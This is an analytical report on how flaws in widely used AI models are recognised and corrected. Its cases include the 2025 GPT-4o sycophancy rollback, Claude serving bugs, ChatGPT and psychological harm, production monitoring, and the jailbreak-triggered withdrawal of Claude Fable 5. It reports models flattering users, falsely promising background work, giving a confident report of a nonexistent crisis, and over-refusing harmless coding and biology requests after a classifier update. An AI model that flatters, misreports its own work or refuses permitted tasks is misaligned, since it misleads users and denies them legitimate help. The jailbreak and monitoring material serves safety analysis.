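Financial regulators worry about how many institutions depend on the same provider, which user counts don't measure. In November 2026, the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

In the same edition, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examined how banks and asset managers use AI. They increasingly use it to score borrowers, detect fraud and manage investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The research found that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. It called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

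Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 financial crisis. At the end of August, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned governments that cyber risk from the most advanced AI models was the "most immediate concern" for the financial system, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. He told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

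Dependence on one provider makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1 percent chance a year of an AI failure that stops their payments. If the failures are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one bank stops in a given year and practically no chance that all of them do. If every failure comes from a provider they all share, there is a 1 percent chance that all 20 stop together. On average, 0.2 banks stop per year in both cases. But customers of a stopped bank can often pay through another bank, which is impossible if all 20 have stopped.

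The ECB and Bailey are warning about what could happen, and neither cites a financial crisis that a shared model has already caused. Bailey's warning also concerns cyberattacks more than a model's own errors. A bank whose staff can do the work by hand would be much less exposed to either.

### Whether business safeguards make depth safe

Deep integrations may be safer than they look, because businesses surround them with permissions, logs and contracts that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since most calls came from agents with a safeguard and very few calls combined high risk with high autonomy. The Drift breach also supports it, because the attacks stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the chatbot's access on 20 August, which they could do without waiting for each customer to act.

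How effective the safeguards must be depends on the stakes. Without safeguards, every failure by the 10,000 business agents would take effect, and the expected harm would be $120,000 a day. Safeguards would have to stop seven in eight failures to reduce that to the chatbot's $15,000. Having a person involved in 73 percent of actions may catch fewer than 73 percent of errors, because a busy reviewer may approve a mistake.

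Hard limits can reduce harm more than reviewers can. If the agents' permissions capped the damage at 1,000 dollars per system, the expected harm would fall to 3,000 dollars a day, even if reviewers still missed half the failures. A cap also limits the damage from errors that nobody anticipated, but it has to cover every way of reaching the money. Binance's attackers used an AI tool to reach engineers' computers and then stole the funds with other credentials, so a spending limit on the tool alone would not have stopped them.

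Logs are weaker protection, because someone has to recognise that an entry is suspicious. Joshua Wright, a security specialist cited by Krebs on Security, uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the build-up of linked access rights that attackers can abuse. Such attacks often go unnoticed because the intruder does only what the account's real owner is allowed to do. A flawed agent could be hard to spot for the same reason, since its mistaken payments would come from an account that makes payments every day. Logs are more useful afterwards, for working out which records the agent changed.

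Contracts mostly determine who pays for losses. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, and about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Such a promise protects customers' money if the company can afford to pay, but compensation can't make stolen data secret again.

Even good safeguards can fail one after another. Binance detected the first infected computer in June, replaced it and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned whom to target next. Safeguards probably make most deep integrations much safer than their permissions alone suggest. Businesses can be less sure that safeguards will stop a rare, severe failure, because they seldom get to test them against one.

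### When a popular assistant can act

The number of users is a better guide than depth of integration to how many people a flaw will harm, but depth is better for judging how large a single loss can be. The number of organisations that share a provider indicates how many could fail at the same time. A popular assistant that gains authority to act can rank high on all three measures, and its weekly user count would not reflect that new authority.

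In August 2026, two months before the theft, Binance launched Agent OS, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency from users' accounts. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), Agent OS has no built-in loss limits. Users can choose to set limits on a separate subaccount. The entry describes possible losses but does not report any actual ones.

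Suppose 1 percent of the chatbot's 500 million users let it manage money, and it takes ten actions a day for each of them. At one failure per million actions, those five million people would see 50 failures a day. If 80 percent of the failures took effect, at a cost of 500 dollars each, the expected harm would be 20,000 dollars a day, more than the 15,000 from everyone's ordinary conversations.

This authority could also spread as quickly as Grok's image editing did. If a false report then led the same model to sell from five million accounts at once, the sales could push prices down, and people who had never used the assistant would lose money too.

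## How long it takes to recognise a flaw

An assistant that loses money for 50 of its five million users each day could go on doing so for weeks, because its provider must first hear about the losses and then accept that they have a common cause. Many of the affected users may blame the market or themselves.

### A simple model of recognition

Suppose users report a fraction r of all failures, every report reaches the provider, and the provider accepts that a flaw exists once it has k reports. On average:

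failures before recognition = k / r

If k is 50 and users report one failure in a thousand, about 50,000 failures happen before recognition. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects only how quickly the failures accumulate. In this invented example, two products both fail once in a million interactions, and each provider takes two days to remove the flaw after recognising it:

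| | Large product | Small product |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 3 billion | 30 million |
| Failures a day | 3,000 | 30 |
| Reports | 3 a day | 1 every 33 days |
| Failures before recognition | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Recognition time | 17 days | about four and a half years |
| Failures during the two-day response | 6,000 | 60 |

The large provider gets its warning much sooner than the smaller one, but after just as many failures, and each day of delay after that adds 100 times as many failures as it would for the smaller one. These figures are averages, and in 95 percent of cases chance alone would put the number of failures before the fiftieth report between about 37,000 and 65,000.

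Few versions of a model last four and a half years. If the small provider replaced its version after nine weeks, it would have received about two reports and would probably never learn of the flaw, which might carry over into the next version.

A provider can also set k lower for more serious harm. If it investigates after a single report of a death, and people report one such death in ten, it acts after ten deaths on average.

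### What breaks the model

In the model, the provider can tell reports of this flaw from other complaints. Suppose instead that it can't, and that the large product already gets 1,000 similar complaints a day, to which the flaw adds three. The daily total varies by about 32 by chance, so nobody would notice three more. It would take 1,000 days for the extra complaints to stand out clearly from this variation (by three standard deviations), and by then the flaw would have caused three million failures.

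Many alarms respond to a percentage rise instead of a count. Three extra complaints on top of 1,000 are a rise of 0.3 percent, so an alarm set at 10 percent would not go off. More users would not help, because ordinary complaints grow along with reports of the flaw. If the provider compares daily totals, a flaw that occurs once in 30,000 interactions would set off the alarm only after 100,000 failures in the large product and 1,000 in the small one. With this kind of alarm, the number of failures before recognition does grow with the number of users.

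Reports may also go to different companies. If ten businesses have built equally popular applications on the flawed model and none passes on its complaints, about 400,000 failures happen before any of them has received 50 reports. At 3,000 failures a day, that takes more than four months instead of 17 days.

Recognition through user reports is slowest when users don't notice the harm, or when they like the harmful behaviour. If recognition takes 50 reports and users report only one failure in 100,000, about five million failures happen first. Public reports can shorten the delay, since one widely shared screenshot may persuade a provider faster than 50 private complaints.

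### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI recognised the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days, although its tests had missed it. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal (a score that trains a model to prefer some answers over others) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

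Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. In an A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day, according to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times carried. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test results and released it.

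The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI had identified the flaw before release and misjudged its importance. In either case, the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers, as Willison (2025) argues in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

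| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI watches early use and feedback, and accepts by Sunday that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins and takes about 24 hours |

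OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the flaw, and about two more to complete its response. The prompt change reduced much of the harm within hours of OpenAI recognising the flaw. OpenAI spread the full rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI probably spent most of the three days deciding what users' complaints meant. It had no shortage of reports, because users complained at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. If ChatGPT sent a billion replies a day and 1 percent were noticeably flattering, 50,000 failures would have happened in about seven minutes. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle. Altman announced on X that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality, but OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had said too little about what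 had changed.

The rollback only partly removed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman later described as too sycophantic. The company chose that version because an older one would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. The milder flaw had therefore been live for about a month before anyone at OpenAI publicly acknowledged it, and hundreds of millions of people then went back to using the version that had it.

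OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### The Claude bugs of 2025 and 2026

Three faults in the software around Claude took longer to find, even though users disliked their effects. One began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback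 and did not start investigating until late August.

By then there were two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software that picks each next word discard the most likely one. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the original bug much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

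A hypothetical example can illustrate why the bug drew so little notice in its first weeks. If users complain about 1 percent of normal answers and 5 percent of degraded ones, a bug that affects 0.8 percent of requests increases complaints by about 3 percent, while one that affects 16 percent increases them by 64 percent. When complaints did jump, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with the change of 29 August.

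Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. The first bug affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. Once the system sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up messages there too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing.

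Anthropic promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on its live systems. Six months later, Claude Code users began to complain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made in March and April 2026. Once again, the company found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first it could not reproduce the faults.

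| Change | Live from | Fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and code errors | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty word selection, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 or 10 |
| Faulty word selection, Claude Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 12 September | 17 or 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
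| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The dates come from Anthropic, which sometimes gives more than one. The first fix, for example, did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's until 16 September, when it was still being rolled out to Amazon's. According to Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company listed the word-selection bug as resolved before it discovered that the bug affected Opus 3.

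Thai characters in an English answer are clearly a fault, which may be why Anthropic found that bug fastest in 2025. It probably found the length limit even faster because it was already investigating. The change of 4 March, which Anthropic made deliberately so that Claude Code would respond faster, lasted longest. Anthropic had told users about it, so recognising the flaw meant accepting that the decision had been wrong.

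The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, so tests of Claude through the API would have missed them. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deleted reasoning from Anthropic's engineers. Some customers took the delay for denial, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies to their complaints.

### Psychological harm from long conversations

OpenAI took months to recognise a different problem with ChatGPT, its effect on some people who talked with it for hours a day. Most of the early dates below come from Khaleej Times and Transformer's *A roundup of AI psychosis stories*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) covers the state lawsuits, and the last entry comes from *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

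| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | An OpenAI researcher finds that its model sometimes gives disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders |
| October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sues the chatbot company Character.AI and Google |
| March 2025 | Altman gets a wave of emails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as no person ever has, and asks colleagues to investigate |
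| June and July 2025 | News outlets report delusions, hospital stays and a death among heavy users |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI admits that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and adds reminders to take a break |
| Late August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in April, sue OpenAI, which acknowledges that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
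| September 2025 | OpenAI starts testing a system that sends sensitive messages to models better suited to them |
| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis |
| November 2025 | The New York Times reports nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospital stays and three deaths |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
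| October 2026 | Eight more states sue |
| December 2026 | 33 private lawsuits are part of one coordinated proceeding in California |

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) admitted the flaw about five months after the March emails. Recognition took longer than that, because the flaw existed before the emails, though nobody knows when it began. A weakness that appears only in long conversations may have existed since ChatGPT's launch.

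The same company recognised the April flattery in three days. A single absurd compliment is easy to see and share, whereas a person who values the chatbot's support may develop a delusion over weeks of private conversation. OpenAI's investigators were also looking for other things at the time, such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for effects of ChatGPT on its users' wellbeing. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, which was an early sign of possible harm. It does not establish that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more.

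Official complaints were scarce. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions an agency that had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia, too few to reach a threshold of 50 reports.

Medical records contain more cases, but they are hard to interpret. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "ChatGPT". Chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions, but the study did not establish that chatbots caused the harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes that many more cases went unrecorded and that part of the rise in recorded cases over time probably reflects growing awareness among staff.

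A commenter on Transformer's roundup objected that mental health visits to American emergency departments had not risen, which is what one would expect if the people having crises while talking to chatbots would have had them anyway. This is a fair reason to doubt a large effect across the population. But a few thousand extra cases would be serious and would hardly show in a national total.

The lawsuits don't settle the question either, because courts have yet to test their allegations. In one, a Wisconsin man with no earlier diagnosis of mental illness blames ChatGPT for a hospital stay of more than 60 days (Steakin, 2025, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*). Still, lawsuits can bring out evidence that a complaint form would not, such as complete conversations and internal messages.

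### What developers monitor in live use

Automated monitoring can remove much of the wait for users' reports. If a monitor catches half of all failures, r rises from one in a thousand to one in two, and 50 reports arrive after 100 failures. The large product in the earlier example would reach 100 failures in 48 minutes.

The difficulty is false alarms. If the monitor also wrongly flags one interaction in 100,000, it adds 30,000 false alarms a day to about 1,500 real detections, and a person or another model has to sort them.

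Many developers now use models to look for flaws. OpenAI searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and groups similar problems. In one case that Sheahan describes, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. In another, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted entire rows, so the user lost data. The method also found problems that users seemed not to notice. It can still miss flaws that leave people cheerful, as flattery often does.

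*CARE* (2026) describes a system in which another company's model inspects a customer-service agent's conversations around the clock. For each conversation it examines closely, the inspecting model records what the customer wanted, what the agent promised, whether the agent broke a rule and how strong the evidence is. The agent therefore never judges its own work, although both models may miss the same flaws. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) tracks how often each version of a chatbot fails in particular ways, such as getting stuck in a loop or answering Hindi speakers in English. The developers then use these failures to train the next version.

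Having a large model read every conversation is expensive. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests a cheaper way to detect chatbot behaviour that may put users at psychological risk. Small classifiers screen the conversations and pass only some to a large model. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, this reduced the large model's work by 97 percent. The study measures what the chatbot does, and according to the paper, only long-term studies of users could establish which patterns lead to harm.

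Monitoring works best for failures that developers have seen before. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of failures in one live system of AI agents. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, but they stopped 87 percent of them from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. In the failure that the paper describes as most frightening, every component worked, yet the system sent its user a confident report about a crisis that did not exist. One system over eight weeks is a small sample, but the result resembles OpenAI's experience with the testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong.

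### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Outsiders cannot see this monitoring, so they depend on news reports, lawsuits and public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the press, and groups them into incidents. One entry includes an article on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week may show signs of mania or psychosis, while another might concern a single person. The number of entries gives little idea of how many people AI has harmed, and it can rise because journalists have become more interested.

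Drug-safety reporting has similar weaknesses. Doctors and patients report only some of the reactions they see, and a report does not prove that the drug was responsible. But a valid report must identify a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Regulators classify reactions with a standard medical dictionary. For some conditions, particularly after vaccination, case definitions specify which symptoms and test results count. Regulators can also compare the number of reports with an estimate of the drug's use, such as the number of prescriptions. Forty reports of liver damage are far more worrying after 200,000 prescriptions than after 20 million.

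*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label, not a proposed diagnosis, so two doctors could disagree about whether a patient has it. Databases also rarely record how long someone used the chatbot or which version they used.

Drug regulators can look for side effects without knowing how widely a drug is used, by comparing the share of its reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for other drugs. A chatbot provider could compare versions in the same way. If 30 of 1,000 complaints about a new version mention flattery, compared with 50 of 10,000 about older ones, the share is six times as high, even if the total number of complaints has not changed. This would help with the background complaints that hid the early Claude bugs, if each complaint records the version. The provider can record the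 version automatically in its own app, but someone using another company's product often cannot supply it.

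## How fast a hosted model can be withdrawn

Once a provider accepts that its model has a flaw, it can make the technical change quickly. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing the model's instructions, and in June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two models worldwide less than five hours after a government order. Deciding what to do often takes longer, because most fixes also take something away from people who use the model harmlessly.

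### The options, from mildest to most drastic

| Option | What it fixes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's instructions | Tone, simple habits, missing facts | The flawed weights, and API customers' own instructions |
| Block some requests | Known dangerous requests | Reworded versions of those requests |
| Disable a feature | Harm done through that feature | Other ways to get the same result |
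| Route users to another model | The flaw, for the requests that move | The other model's flaws |
| Roll back | Everything the new version introduced | Flaws the earlier version already had |
| Withdraw | All use of the hosted version | Copies, past answers, and users' need for a replacement |

Changing the instructions is fastest because the provider only has to edit text that the model reads before each conversation. For example, Willison (2026) recorded that Claude's instructions in August 2026 described the June shutdown, which happened after the model's training data ended.

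A list of forbidden phrases can also go live quickly, but people soon find other wordings. A trained classifier catches more of these but takes longer to build, and it may reach some customers later than others. According to Anthropic's help pages, on 6 August the company updated the classifier that screens biology questions to Claude Fable 5 in its own apps and developer platform, and was due to extend the update later to the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

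Features are easy to remove when the product works without them. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Google pulled an AI feature from Google Earth after a day, and Meta pulled an Instagram photo tool after a week. The limits on Grok's image editing took longer to impose and left other routes open.

Routing keeps a service running, but users may not know they are getting weaker answers. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that made its answers worse when people asked how to build powerful AI models. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

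Withdrawal is the most drastic option because all users lose access to the model. It can technically be faster than a rollback because the provider doesn't have to deploy another version. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, then found a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak).

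Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) describes the talks that followed, and *Amazon Web Services incident* (Pingoru, 2026) has a copy of Amazon's status notice.

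| Eastern time, Friday 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, according to one of them |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export-control order |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access everywhere |
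| 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful request to Fable 5 |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's first failed request |

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The request at 6:57 pm Pacific time worked and the one at 6:59 pm failed, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. This is one person's report from one interface, but Axios also reported that users lost access at about 10 pm Eastern (7 pm Pacific). Shutting off access may have taken much less time, since Anthropic first had to work out how to comply.

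The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that before the ultimatum, the government had given no sign that it saw a threat. That is hard to reconcile with an official's account of hours of talks that morning.

The order barred access only for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

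Restoring the models took nearly a hundred times as long as removing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

### What happened to customers and resellers

Anthropic did not automatically redirect Fable's traffic to another model. Willison's script got a "not found" error with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. A person can follow that advice in seconds, but software fails unless its owner has set up a fallback.

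GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in all versions of Copilot, its programming assistant, on the evening of the order. On GitLab, a rival platform, users who picked Fable 5 in one chat tool got errors until engineers removed the model, according to GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026). In the meantime, those users could switch to another model by hand. The cloud company Vercel told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether the model would return.

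Switching to another model did not always let work continue. A writer at ServeTheHome had a software project "stopped in its tracks" because Opus was much less accurate at it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for forgotten internal tools and automated workflows that might call Fable. It also advised them to check their customer commitments, validation procedures and sector rules before moving to a substitute. Those checks could take a regulated business far longer than changing the model's name in its code.

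Fable also returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained. In more than 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported and sends the request to Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic's monitoring might detect that many attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

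The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that soon after access returned, users complained of restrictions on coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions.

### Whether the flaw justified withdrawal

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It also argued that no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

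Officials thought the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. They had some reason for caution, since Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, a short voluntary pause might have spared Anthropic's customers an 18-day shutdown.

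Later tests support Anthropic's view of this jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

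However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, after the shutdown. On 12 June, nobody could rule out that a variation of the technique would give access to more dangerous abilities. The tests also suggest that the shutdown did little to prevent the reported behaviour, because Opus 4.8, the model the error message recommended, could find the same vulnerabilities.

The order may also have had a weak legal basis. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

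### Why the decision can take longer than the switch

A provider that suspects a serious flaw has to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while the model stays live. Suppose withdrawal costs the provider $4 million a day in revenue and its customers $6 million a day in lost work. If the flaw is real, it does $100 million of harm a day. Counting everyone's losses, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 10 percent.

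If the provider ignores its customers' losses and expects to pay for only a twentieth of the harm, withdrawing the model saves it money only when the chance of harm exceeds 80 percent. An official who would be blamed for an attack but not for the lost work might want the model withdrawn at 1 percent. The provider and the official could therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

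A company that withdraws a model can lose revenue permanently if customers never return. Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release for fear of a similar order. That fear could lead companies to test more, but it could also discourage them from reporting jailbreaks to the government.

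Contracts add pressure to keep a model running because they may promise customers a minimum percentage of time in service. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend exceptions for dangerous models. Without such an exception, a provider might have to pay customers after withdrawing a dangerous model, or might restore the model too early.

Every application built on a model makes it harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples of quick withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. They point out that neither had been live long enough for much to depend on it. Fable 5 also lasted three days, but by then GitHub, GitLab and Vercel already had it in their products.

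Finally, there may be no safe version to return to. When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, it restored a version with a milder form of the same flaw. If every earlier version shares a weakness, the developer can only add blocks, make a repair that may take weeks, or shut down the service.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

Users can be an obstacle to withdrawing a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Some people cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and others complained that the change had disrupted their routines, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

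Altman relented the next day and promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He also admitted that removing the older models so abruptly had been a mistake, according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*. On 12 August he announced that GPT-4o was again available by default to all paying users and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI did not present the removal as a safety measure. But on 4 August it admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and four days later it agreed to restore the model, partly because people were attached to it. The warmth that made GPT-4o risky for some users was also what many of them wanted back. If a provider withdraws a model because it encourages dependence, the most dependent users are likely to object most strongly.

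Their distress can be real even if the model was bad for them. One user wrote on Reddit that GPT-4.5, another of the removed models, had been "my only friend", and that its replacement answered in a single sentence (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users*).

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5* (Kim, 2026). The protests had kept it there for six more months, but only for paying users. API customers can use it until January 2027.

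### Plans for correcting a released model

O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers should prepare for dangerous flaws before they appear. Their plan has four stages:

1. In preparation, the developer sets thresholds for action, decides who may order a shutdown, and arranges fallbacks with customers whose services affect people's safety.
2. During monitoring, staff and automated systems look for trouble and pass serious cases upwards.
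3. In execution, the developer contains the harm, works on the cause, and tells the government and affected companies.
4. In recovery, it tests the repaired model, preferably with outsiders, before restoring it, and then investigates what went wrong.

The plan lets developers combine restrictions. A company might keep a model running for a short list of approved users, such as emergency services, and move everyone else to an older version. It might also let any of several people order a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. In one of their scenarios, the head of a night shift shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep.

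Developers have since adopted several of these ideas, though not necessarily because of the paper:

| Proposal | Practice by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Send risky requests to a less capable model | Fable 5 sends flagged requests to Opus models |
| Keep or restore access for approved users first | Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5 |
| Monitor around the clock | Anthropic announced a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks at all hours |
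| Tell the government about serious problems | Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly |
| Have outsiders test the repair | A US government centre tested Fable 5's new safeguards |
| Agree on thresholds for action | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a severity scale |

Anthropic's draft severity scale might have helped in June. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, since it was a fairly ordinary request. Anthropic's June outline has no rule for combining the scores, so officials and the company could still have reached different conclusions.

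Fallbacks are less developed. Vercel lets customers choose a model that takes over when another fails (*Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*), but they have to set this up themselves. GitLab's errors suggest that even large software companies had not prepared for a model to become unavailable overnight. The decision to withdraw Fable came from a dispute that began with a phone call about something else, not from a threshold or a person named in a plan.

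### The harm of sudden withdrawal

Withdrawal can hurt people who had nothing to do with the flaw. The June order also cut off the Glasswing organisations, which used Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The first to regain access waited two weeks. Any weakness they would have found in that time went unfixed for longer, while attackers could still use other companies' models.

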